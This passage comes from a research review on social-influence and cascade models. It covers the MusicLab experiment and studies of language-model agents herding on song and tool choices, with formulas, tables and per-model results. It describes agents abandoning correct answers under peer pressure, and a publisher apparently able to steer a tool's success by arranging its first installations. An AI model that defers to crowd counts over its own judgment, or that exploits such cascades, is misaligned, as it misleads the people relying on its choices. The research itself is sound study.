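where vᵢ is the visibility of its position on the list. For a list in a fixed order and r below 1, they prove that the shares converge to a single outcome, in which each product's share is proportional to (vᵢqᵢ) raised to the power 1/(1 − r). The table applies their results to two tools in equally visible positions.

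| Strength of feedback (r) | Two equal tools | Better tool's share when qualities are 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (agents ignore counts) | 50% each | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50% each | 59% |
| 0.9 | 50% each | 86% |
| 1 | Any split is equally likely (from counts of 1 and 1) | 100% |
| 2 | One tool takes nearly everything, by chance | Close to 100% or close to 0% |

Moderate feedback therefore helps the better tool by magnifying a small difference in quality in the same way in every world. At r = 2, early luck can outweigh that difference. The worse tool tends to keep gaining once its share passes about 55%, because its lead in the counts then outweighs its lower quality. In simulations by Maldonado and colleagues with 50 songs and a million visitors per run, download numbers varied little from run to run at r = 0.5 and r = 0.75, but at r = 1.25 different songs dominated the market in different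 runs.

These are long-run results, and a market can take a very long time to reach them. At r = 1 the better tool is certain to take the whole market eventually. But if both tools start with one installation, the model implies that the worse one still leads in about 23% of worlds after 1,000 installations and in about 7% after a million. A researcher who looked after 1,000 installations would therefore find considerable unpredictability, although it would eventually disappear.

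A simpler model leads to a similar conclusion. Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009), in *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, suppose that a person picks option A with probability

βπ + (1 − β)f

where π is the probability of picking A without social influence, f is A's current share, and β is the weight on the person's own preference. Van de Rijt's example of a fading majority used this rule with β = 0.5. With any β above zero, the share eventually returns to π. But the distance to π shrinks only as the number of choices raised to the power −β. Halving the distance takes four times as many choices if β = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if β = 0.1. Self-correction can therefore be certain in theory and negligible in practice.

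### Information cascades

The models described so far assume that counts influence choices. The theory of information cascades explains why a rational chooser would follow others. Banerjee introduced it in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in a separate paper that year.

The example of Ann, Bob and Carol is the simplest version. Good and bad tools are equally likely, each private hint is right with probability p, and choosers see all earlier decisions in order. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. A rational chooser needs to know only d, the number of adoptions minus rejections. An adoption cascade begins at d = 2, where Carol was, and a rejection cascade begins at d = −2. Between those limits, private hints still affect decisions.

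Suppose six hints arrive in the order good, good, bad, bad, bad, bad. The first two choosers adopt, which brings d to 2, and the other four then adopt despite their bad hints. If the bad hints arrive first, all six choosers reject. Someone who saw all six hints would reject in both cases, because four of them are bad.

Cascades start early. When hints are weak, the first two choosers start one about 75% of the time, and the chance that none has started after ten choosers is about one in a thousand. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the probability that the cascade is correct as

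p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

For hints that are right 70% of the time, this comes to about 75%, compared with 70% for someone choosing alone. If choosers could see one another's hints, a long line of them would become almost certain of the right answer. Seeing only one another's decisions gives them less than a fifth of that gain.

Banerjee's model has a continuous range of options, and only one of them earns a reward. A chooser may have no hint about which one it is, and any hint is either exactly right or random. An option that somebody has already chosen may be the right one, so copying it is better than choosing something close to it. Wrong cascades therefore occur in this model too.

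Download counts don't show the order of choices or how many people looked at a tool and declined it. They also don't directly show what each choice was based on, as *Sequential Naive Learning* (2021) points out. *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* (Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman, 2012) models consumers who see only total purchases, and tests the model on the MusicLab data. In this model, consumers always end up ignoring inferior products, but they may either learn that a good product is good or ignore it too. The lasting mistake is therefore to ignore a good product, whereas in the simple cascade model people can also adopt a bad one forever.

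The theories also differ in how much weight a large count deserves. Once a cascade has begun, later choices reveal no new information, so a rational agent would treat 10,000 adoptions in a row as hardly more informative than the first two, whereas all 10,000 carry weight in an urn model. A cascade is also fragile, because one piece of public evidence as reliable as a single private hint can be enough to break it. If a reviewer reported a fault in the leading tool, agents in a cascade might abandon it at once, while agents that weigh counts might keep installing it for a long time.

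### The model fitted to MusicLab

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, fitted a model with two steps to the MusicLab data. A listener first picks a song to try. The probability of trying song i is

vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the visibility of the song's current position, Dᵢ is its download count, and Aᵢ is the attraction of its title, measured by listens in the independent condition. The constant α sets how much titles matter relative to counts. The listener then downloads the song with probability qᵢ, which is the song's quality. Later papers call this a trial-offer model because people try a product before deciding whether to take it.

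Krumme and colleagues use "appeal" for Aᵢ alone, whereas the appeal that Salganik and colleagues measured combines the attraction of the title with the quality of the music. The two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.012), so an attractive title did little to predict whether people would like the song. A tool's description could be an equally poor predictor of how good the tool is.

If the Aᵢ add up to 1, the counts carry as much total weight as the titles after α downloads. The best fit was α = 900 for the grid experiment and α = 200 for the list experiment. Each world had about 1,000 downloads, so the counts outweighed the titles for most of the list experiment but only near the end of the grid experiment.

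With these values, the simulated list worlds had an average Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the experiment, and an unpredictability of 0.012, compared with 0.0127. The model fit the grid less closely, where the simulated Gini coefficient was 0.40 and the experimental one was 0.35. Krumme and colleagues chose α to match these figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be.

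They also ran the list model for 100,000 listens, 40 times as long as the experiment. The Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. Unpredictability fell to 0.0083 with visible counts and to 0.00005 without them. Downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51 because people were trying better songs. The simulation partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether MusicLab would have corrected itself. Listeners got better at finding good songs, as van de Rijt would expect, but large differences in market share remained between worlds, as Salganik and Watts would expect.

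### Sorting by popularity or by quality

The usual argument for ranking by popularity relies on the wisdom of the crowd. As *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains, good options should become popular early, and the ranking should then make them easier to find. Whether this works depends on how much attention the top of the list gets.

Analytis and colleagues study this effect by itself. In their model, users look at an entry with a probability that depends on its position and click on it if it is relevant to them. The site sorts entries by number of clicks, and clicks have no other influence. They prove that the order eventually stops changing. An order can be final only if each entry, in its current place, attracts more clicks than the entry below it.

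Suppose users look at the top entry with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and tool A is relevant to 60% of users and tool B to 50%. If A is on top, it gets clicks from 48% of users and B from 20%. If B is on top, it gets clicks from 40% and A from 24%. In either order, the top tool gets more clicks and stays on top, so A ends with either 71% or 38% of all clicks, depending on early luck. If users looked at the second entry with probability 0.7 instead, B in first place would get clicks from 40% of users and A from 42%, so A would eventually overtake B and stay on top.

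A worse entry can therefore stay ahead if its advantage in visibility outweighs its disadvantage in quality. The advantage that Hogg and Lerman measured for the top position would keep even a very poor leader ahead of a good rival halfway down the list. When popularity determines position, position bias is enough to make outcomes unpredictable, even though nobody in this model knowingly follows the crowd.

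Van Hentenryck and colleagues consider a fixed list that sorts products by quality and still shows download counts. In their trial-offer model, the probability that the next download is product i is proportional to vᵢ(Aᵢ + Dᵢ)qᵢ, where vᵢ is the visibility of its position, Aᵢ its initial appeal, Dᵢ its download count and qᵢ its quality. This makes the market an urn model in which products' downloads grow at different rates. The best product grows fastest because it has both the highest quality and the most visible position. They prove that its market share converges to 100% with probability 1.

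They compared the rankings in simulations of 400 worlds, each with 50 songs and 20,000 trials. When songs were ranked by quality, the best song received the most downloads in every world, and its total varied very little between worlds. Ranking by popularity made the totals vary widely and led to fewer downloads overall. These simulations, not a theorem, show that popularity ranking is unpredictable when download counts are visible. The proof by Analytis and colleagues covers the case where only position matters.

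Under a fixed order, the best tool can lose. Maldonado and colleagues note that when r = 1, the market goes to the product with the highest vᵢqᵢ, whatever the order. On an alphabetical list, a tool with quality 0.4 in a position with visibility 0.8 scores 0.32, while a tool with quality 0.6 in a position with visibility 0.5 scores 0.30. The worse tool would then take the entire market in every world. Ranking by quality also does not always produce the most purchases. For r below 1, Maldonado and colleagues construct a market of three products in which swapping the second and third raises purchases per visitor from 0.80 to 0.92, because the best product then has a weaker rival in second place.

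A registry also has to know the quality of its tools to rank by it. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) estimates quality as downloads divided by trials. In its simulations, which began with ten trials of each song, the estimates quickly became accurate. A tool registry could similarly divide the number of installations that agents keep by the number they make, but a leaderboard that records only installations lacks the data.

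The theorem on quality ranking shows that a market can be concentrated without being unpredictable. The same product takes the whole market in every world, so inequality rises to its maximum and the difference between worlds falls to zero. A registry that sorted its tools by reliable test results might eliminate the unpredictability that MusicLab found and still leave nearly all agents dependent on a single tool.

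### What to measure in AI agents

The most important unknown is how an agent's choice responds to counts. Experimenters can measure this by showing an agent the same two tools with different counts and recording how often it picks each. In the model with strength r, counts of 600 and 400 have the same effect as 60 and 40. In the model that Krumme and colleagues fitted to the list experiment, with α = 200 and two equally attractive and visible tools, the probability of trying the tool with the higher count would rise from 53% at 60 and 40 to 58% at 600 and 400. Testing both pairs would help to show which model fits agents better.

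Agents may also respond abruptly to popularity. The smooth curves in these models can come from a varied population, in which some people follow a small lead and others only a large one. Copies of one language model may all switch at the same point. If every copy installs the more popular tool once it is 10% ahead, they will all choose the top entry from then on, even though a single copy would not seem unusually influenced by popularity.

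Researchers would be able to measure the visibility of each position and the attraction of each tool's description by showing agents shuffled lists without popularity counts. Repeating the test with different language models, prompts and random seeds would show how much agents' own preferences vary, and therefore how much early luck could affect which tools become popular.

For the trial step, researchers need to measure separately how many tools an agent tries, how reliably it recognises a bad one, and whether dropping a tool lowers that tool's count. If an agent never reconsiders its first choice, the second step disappears, and quality affects the model only where a tool's description reveals it.

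The remaining quantities are properties of the registry, including the starting counts, the delay between updates and the share of installations that are counted. Agents that follow the counts but don't report their installations only slow the feedback loop. In the basic urn, if a random tenth of agents report, the market needs ten times as many agents to reach the same point, but the final shares are just as unpredictable. Agents that report their installations but ignore the counts act like the weight β on people's own preferences, pulling the market back towards what agents would choose by themselves.

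## The MusicLab design repeated with language models

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues published the closest test so far of whether the MusicLab results hold for AI agents. They repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 agents, almost twelve times the number of people who took part in MusicLab. The agents chose among songs rather than tools. The experiment kept MusicLab's structure, except that the agents read lyrics instead of listening to music.

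### Design

Each agent was a separate run of a model, with no memory of any other agent. Its prompt began with a persona consisting of an age, a gender, a country and two favourite music genres. Hashemi and colleagues drew the ages, genders and countries to resemble those of the original participants. Without personas, all the agents in an independent world would have had the same task and songs, so any differences between their answers would have come almost entirely from randomness in the model's text generation.

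The agent saw a list of 48 titles, such as "Moonlight Laundry" and "Cactus in the Rain", and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four songs, about 150 words each, and answered yes or no to recommending each one. Every yes added one to that song's count. The researchers set the number of picks at four because MusicLab's listeners had sampled just under four songs on average. They used newly generated songs because a model's training data might have included the original 48 and signs of how popular they were.

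For each model, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds with counts, each with 720 agents. In eight of the 16, the weak-influence condition, the titles appeared in a new random order for each agent, as in MusicLab's grid experiment. In the other eight, the strong-influence condition, the most recommended song came first and the researchers told agents this in the prompt, as in the list experiment. Agents saw the counts beside the titles and again beside the lyrics. The researchers explained in the prompt what the counts were but did not tell agents to follow them.

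The song experiment has far fewer independent observations than agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) let copies of one model talk to each other for 30 rounds. Afterwards, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies that had not talked. The researchers conclude that each interacting population counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. The agents in the song experiment never talked, but the counts connected each one to all the earlier agents in its world, so each combination of model and condition has eight independent observations, not 5,760.

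### Measuring divergence

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a market is, but it ignores which songs are at the top. Hashemi and colleagues therefore used a further measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to compare each world with the independent condition. If song i has a share of pᵢ in a world with counts and qᵢ in the independent world, the divergence is

D = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The measure is zero when every song has the same share in both worlds, and it grows as recommendations move to songs that agents would not have favoured on their own. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count before calculating the shares, because a song that no independent agent recommended would otherwise make the result infinite.

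Suppose three songs have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when agents choose alone, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in a world with counts. The Gini coefficient is the same because only the order has changed. The divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.3 × ln(1) + 0.5 × ln(2.5), or about 0.27.

D is an average over recommendations, so a D of 0.27 means that a typical recommendation went to a song whose share was e^0.27, or about 1.3, times what it would have been without counts.

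### Divergence and unpredictability

All 13 models diverged significantly from their own independent choices in both conditions, and all became less predictable. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as humans did under weak influence and about four times as much under strong influence.

Under strong influence, the mean divergence was 1.19, so a typical recommendation went to a song with more than three times its independent share. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, diverged much less than models that answer directly. The eight non-reasoning models averaged 1.62. This implies an average of about 0.5 for the five reasoning models, much closer to the human figure of about 0.3.

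These multiples probably exaggerate the difference between agents and people, because D is very sensitive to songs that started with almost no share. A song that rises from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.46 to the divergence, while one that rises from 2% to 10% adds only 0.16. The agents' independent choices were more unequal than those of MusicLab's listeners, so more songs probably started near zero.

Unpredictability, which uses plain differences in share, shows a smaller contrast between agents and people. Under strong influence it averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, a little under twice the 0.0127 that Krumme and colleagues reported for MusicLab's list experiment. Multiplying unpredictability by 24, half the number of songs, gives the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match another world. This fraction is about 57% for the agents and about 30% for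 people, compared with 7% for two groups of agents who saw no counts. It is 70% for the non-reasoning models and an implied 37% or so for the reasoning models, which makes the reasoning models only slightly less predictable than people by this measure.

### Concentration with and without counts

| Average Gini coefficient | No counts | Counts, random order | Counts, sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
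| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight non-reasoning models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |
| People in MusicLab | 0.24 (grid), 0.19 (list) | about 0.34 | about 0.50 |

When agents saw no one else's choices, their own choices were already almost as concentrated as those of MusicLab's listeners who saw the sorted list. The obvious explanation is a shared prior, since copies of one model tend to like the same titles and lyrics even when their personas differ. The agents' choices were also highly predictable, as two groups of independent agents chose nearly the same songs. Showing agents the counts made their choices more concentrated and much harder to predict.

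Inequality rose in all 13 models under strong influence and in all but GPT-5 nano under weak influence. Hashemi and colleagues report that it rose less in the reasoning models than in humans. This is clear under strong influence, where the increase was 0.19 for the reasoning models and 0.31 for humans. Under weak influence, they put the human increase at 0.153, but they appear to have compared MusicLab's grid worlds with the independent condition of the list experiment. Compared with the grid's own independent condition, the human increase is only about 0.10, less than the reasoning models' 0.13.

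Sorting the list contributed less to inequality for agents than for people. Three quarters of the agents' increase in inequality was already present when the counts appeared in random order, compared with about a third of the human increase. The further rise in inequality under strong influence was not statistically significant, although divergence and unpredictability did increase significantly. One likely reason is that a language model processes all 48 counts wherever they are on the list, while a person skimming a long page may miss the largest. A registry that shuffled its tools but left the install counts visible might therefore do little to stop agents from herding.

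### What the first 30 agents decided

Hashemi and colleagues also tested how much the earliest choices determined the later ones. In each world, they correlated the songs' shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among the other 690. They also correlated the songs' shares among all 720 agents with their appeal. The table shows both correlations under strong influence and each model's score on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

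| Model | Reasoning model | Index score | Correlation with appeal | Correlation of first 30 with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 48 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 39 | 0.831 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 35 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 24 | 0.674 | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 21 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 19 | 0.633 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 19 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
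| Qwen3-Next 80B | No | 14 | 0.151 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 7 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 7 | 0.177 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 6 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 1 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| People (list experiment) | – | – | 0.557 | 0.723 |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, is the extreme case. The first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while appeal barely predicted the shares (0.118). These 30 agents, about 4% of the total, in effect determined the market's outcome, which differed between worlds. This is close to the limiting case in the mathematical models where every agent copies the current leaders.

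GPT-5 is near the other end. The choices of its first 30 agents also predicted those of the rest well (0.889), but so did appeal (0.815). Early and late agents would largely agree even without influencing each other, because they like the same songs. A high correlation between early and late choices is therefore not evidence of a cascade by itself. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Under strong influence, it averaged 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the others.

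Under weak influence, GPT-5 was the only model in which appeal predicted shares better than the first 30 agents' recommendations did (0.885 against 0.823). The same pattern was much clearer in people (0.740 for appeal against 0.316 for the first 30 participants). Part of that difference is probably noise. MusicLab's worlds recorded about 1,000 downloads from 700 people, so 30 participants would have made only about 40 downloads among 48 songs, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

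For most of these models, the result was hard to predict before the market opened but became easy to predict soon afterwards. Ormerod and Glass had found a weaker version of this pattern in MusicLab, where the early leader won about half the time. If agents treated tools as Gemma 3 4B treated songs, a publisher who arranged the first few dozen installations of a new tool could largely determine whether it succeeded.

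### Little self-correction

Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test, which compares how well earlier and later choices agree with appeal. Agreement had improved over time in 15 of MusicLab's 16 worlds. Among the agents, it improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. This held even though the reasoning models were less susceptible to the counts.

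An average near zero can have different causes in different models. GPT-5's average may be near zero partly because its agents followed appeal closely from the start, which left little to correct. Gemma 3 4B's agents had plenty to correct but kept recommending the early leaders.

Hashemi and colleagues also acknowledge that the results don't rule out eventual self-correction. If agents give little weight to their own preferences, self-correction can be certain in the long run but too slow to appear in a world of 720 agents. Van de Rijt's optimism about human markets depended on people keeping substantial preferences of their own, and many of these models seem not to have done so after seeing the counts.

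### Capability and reasoning

Models with higher scores on the Intelligence Index herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.851 under strong influence and −0.551 under weak influence, though the second was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The correlations between score and unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own independent baseline, were −0.733 and −0.719.

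Three benchmarks in which models carry out longer tasks as agents make up half the weight of version 4.1 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the index is a reasonable guide to the abilities an agent needs to choose and use tools.

With only 13 models, however, it is hard to separate the effect of general ability from that of reasoning. The reasoning models scored 32.0 on average and the others 11.4, so any advantage of reasoning would also appear as an advantage of a high score. Nor do score and reasoning fully predict how well each model followed appeal. GPT-4o scores 11 and does not reason before answering, yet its choices followed appeal about as well as those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and much better than those of GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a score of 19. Among the three Gemma models, the middle one followed appeal best, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

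Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly in *LLMs Trust Their Own* by comparing the same models with and without it. They showed 12 models the answers of a unanimous majority of peers. When they instructed the models to reason in writing first, the conformity rate fell from 13.3% to 6.7% on the same questions. The majority was fixed, so the test can't show what happens in a feedback loop, but it does support the view that reasoning itself reduces conformity, rather than just being a feature of better models.

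Hashemi and colleagues also found references to popularity in every DeepSeek-R1 reasoning log from the worlds with counts. The prompt had mentioned the counts, so a model that merely restated its task would also have mentioned them. The measured divergence is better evidence that the model followed the counts.

### Checks on the result

Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their output is. The main experiment used 1.0 for the eight non-reasoning models, and the researchers repeated the strong-influence condition for them at 0.7. The lower temperature did not weaken the cascades, as it might have if random noise in the early choices had been driving them. Mean divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and was higher in seven of the eight models. Unpredictability rose from 0.0292 to 0.0306. The less random agents may have varied less at the start, but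 they seem to have followed the counts at least as closely.

When agents picked 12 songs to inspect instead of four, mean divergence under strong influence across all 13 models fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. For the reasoning models, divergence fell to 0.31, about the level of MusicLab's listeners, though those listeners sampled only about four songs each.

Unpredictability fell less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201, so 48% of one world's recommendations would have to move to match another's, down from 57%. Relative to the independent condition, however, unpredictability rose from 8.6 to 13.0 times as high, because agents who saw no counts became more consistent when they examined more songs. The human experiment with only ten songs had suggested that social influence disappears when people can try everything. When these agents examined a quarter of the list, most of the unpredictability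 remained.

The researchers also checked whether agents simply preferred the top of the list. In the independent condition, where the order was random, most models picked from all 48 positions almost equally often. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early positions, and people showed a much stronger one. Position bias can't explain the weak-influence results, since each agent saw a different order. It could still contribute under strong influence if agents trust the top of a list more when they know that popularity determines the order. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this by listing the least popular songs first. An agent that prefers early positions would then pick unpopular songs, while one that responds to the counts would pick the popular songs at the bottom.

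Some of the concentration in MusicLab's sorted list came from listeners who never scrolled down. If position bias was indeed small among the agents, the strong-influence figures may understate how much more susceptible the agents were than people to the counts themselves.

### Limits of the comparison with people

Other differences make it uncertain how much more susceptible agents are than people. People heard the songs, while agents read the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues considered using audio, but few models accept it, and in an earlier test three of five audio models did no worse with noise or an unrelated track in place of the music. MusicLab's listeners also decided how many songs to play and downloaded songs to keep, whereas the agents recommended songs to others. No one has yet run the new version with human participants. The researchers therefore treat the human results as a qualitative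 benchmark. Comparisons between the 13 models are firmer because all of them had the same songs and task.

The models may also have known what the experiment was about. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes an audit of 576 social simulations with language models. Given only the instructions for a simulation, six recent models identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of cases for experiments on conformity and peer influence. The audit also repeated an earlier experiment on herding, but replaced the stated number of peers behind each answer with a round-table discussion. The models then changed their answers less often. A model that recognised MusicLab could have acted out the herding it knew from the original experiment.

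This criticism weakens the experiment as a study of human behaviour, but it matters less for agents in a registry, because an agent on skills.sh also sees an explicit count. However, an agent installing an email tool would have no famous experiment to imitate, and might follow the counts less for that reason.

### From songs to tools

Some features of the experiment probably made it understate how much agents would herd when choosing tools. The agents could inspect four songs before recommending any, and the comparison with 12 picks shows that more inspection keeps choices closer to appeal. An agent that installs the first plausible tool without trying others inspects less than these agents did. The agents in the experiment also read the full lyrics, whereas an agent choosing a tool usually reads only its description. Their prompt didn't tell them to prefer popular songs, while *find-skills*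 tells agents to prefer skills with many installs.

Tools that do nearly the same job would make the problem worse, because an agent choosing between them has little information besides the count.

Other features point the other way, most importantly that a song has no right answer. An agent that installs a broken email tool can see that the email did not arrive, whereas one that recommends a poor song never finds out. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested how easily a unanimous wrong group could move 23 models off answers they had got right alone. The models abandoned their correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact in their own words. In subjects where models could reliably work out the answer, reasoning made them better at both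 resisting wrong peers and accepting correct ones.

By analogy, an agent that tests a tool can work out whether it is good, so it should be harder to mislead. An agent that judges only by the description can't check, so its situation is closer to recall. The song experiment is therefore a poor guide to agents that test their tools, because it had no right answer, but this matters much less for agents that don't test them.

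The experiment's conditions were also unusually favorable to feedback, because counts started at zero, updated after each agent and included every recommendation. An established registry may meet none of these conditions. Agents there might still follow the existing leader, but chance differences in early choices would be unlikely to produce a new one.

Familiarity should have a similar effect. The songs were new to every model, but a well-known tool may appear many times in the models' training data. The models would then share a prior about the tool, making the market unequal but predictable.

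Each population consisted of copies of one model, but agents built on many models may use the same registry. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that groups of differing agents were less prone to develop a shared bias, so a mixed population may also herd less on tools. However, the personas gave the agents a variety of tastes that copies of a coding agent may lack when all are asked for a tool to send email. With less variety, the winner would be easier to predict, but the agents' choices might be even more concentrated.

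### Stronger models

The experiment included none of the strongest models of December 2026. Its highest-scoring model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 48. In June, Artificial Analysis had already scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.5 at 55 on version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Their scores can't be compared directly with those in the experiment because Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October with different benchmarks.

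Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility to decline as models improve, at least on tasks as simple as recommending a song. They are less confident about harder tasks. Their agents could not talk to one another and had nothing to gain by agreeing. The researchers think cascades could become more likely if tasks grow more complex along with the models and if social pressure and incentives strengthen the influence of other agents.

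The trend across the 13 models makes the first part of this forecast plausible for tools too, particularly for agents that reason before choosing. Even if that part is correct, the results for weaker models would still be relevant, because developers have a reason to run routine agents on cheaper models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task in the index, the highest of 73 models.

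A high index score also did not guarantee that agents chose independently. When the counts appeared in random order, the choices of the first 30 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.947 with the choices of the remaining agents, while appeal had a correlation of 0.741 with them. This gap was twice as large as GPT-4o's, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6's index score was more than four times as high.

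## Other experiments in which AI agents see one another's choices

In several other experiments, agents that could see one another's choices also tended to follow them. The main exception is a trading experiment in which language models herded less than finance professionals did.

### Two meaningless options

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), a ScienceAlert news article, describes an experiment from the paper *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). The agents in it had no reason to prefer either of two options. The researchers created groups of up to 1,000 agents, all running on the same model, and randomly assigned each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current opinions of all the others, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of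 earlier turns, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, after about ten turns each. Those built on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of a group holds the first option, m is 0.2, and the next agent picks that option with probability 0.55 if β is 0.5, 0.60 if β is 1, and 0.77 if β is 3.

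Near an even split, β has almost the same effect as the feedback strength r in the urn models, and the threshold is again 1. The group stays close to evenly divided if β is below 1 and forms a majority if β is above 1. The whole group agrees quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Since the formula treats both options alike, chance decides which one wins.

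For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, so each of them had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tested.

More capable models therefore followed the majority more closely, whereas in the song experiment they herded less. Agents could judge a song by its lyrics, but the options here were meaningless, so an agent that followed the majority wasn't overriding any judgment of its own. The experiment is closest to a registry that lists several tools with the same description, except that these agents could change their choices, while agents in a registry add to a running total of installations.

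### Groups stuck on the option they like less

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with options that models might have views about. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, with a few such as pizza and pasta. Their formula adds a bias, h, which is positive if agents lean towards the first option:

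P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

If the bias is weak enough relative to the majority force, a group can remain on the option its members like less. Suppose β is 2 and agents choose A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split (h = 0.2). If more than about 72% of the group starts on B, the formula predicts that B's share will rise to about 94% and stay there. If fewer start on B, it predicts that the group will move to A. If agents chose A more than about 74% of the time at an even split, no initial majority could keep the group on B.

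Agents built on Gemma 3 27B showed this behaviour when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs moved towards each option, and when 90% did, virtually all runs ended at biological sex classification. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", agents built on the same model returned to renewable energy from every starting split.

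The researchers estimated that a group could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. They checked the formula on 20 pairs for each model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the less favoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

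In van de Rijt's example of a fading false majority, people always give half the weight to their own taste. The example doesn't apply to this formula, because with an S-shaped response a large majority can outweigh an agent's own leaning almost completely.

The researchers created these false majorities, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would arise by chance. But a market that starts from zero has no balanced group, and the first choice creates a majority of 100%. If the formula held there, the first agent in the example would choose B with probability 0.31, and if it did, the second would also choose B with probability 0.96.

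Temporary influence can also have a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents permanently changed the opinion of a group of 50, but on the energy question even 225 had no lasting effect.

Within each of three model families, the larger model tended to have a stronger majority force, although the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. The force also held steady or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, unlike in the earlier experiment. One possible reason the more capable models did not conform less is that the researchers used models without extended reasoning, or turned it off or down to its minimum. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) reports that, in a separate simulation, smaller models conformed more and reasoning models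 resisted influence better. The evidence on reasoning is therefore more consistent than the evidence on size.

Most pairs of models also leaned the same way across topics, particularly pairs from the same family. The judgments of a registry's users may therefore vary less than one would expect from the number of different models they run.

### Popularity on simulated platforms

The closest predecessor to Hashemi and colleagues' study is probably *Exploring the choice behavior of large language models* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which used a question-and-answer platform. According to Hashemi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues studied choices made independently, with accumulating engagement counts, and with popularity planted by the researchers. They found that popularity reinforced preferences the models already had, but also shifted choices towards popular alternatives. The shift matters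 more here, because reinforcement alone would only enlarge a lead that the models' existing preferences already made predictable.

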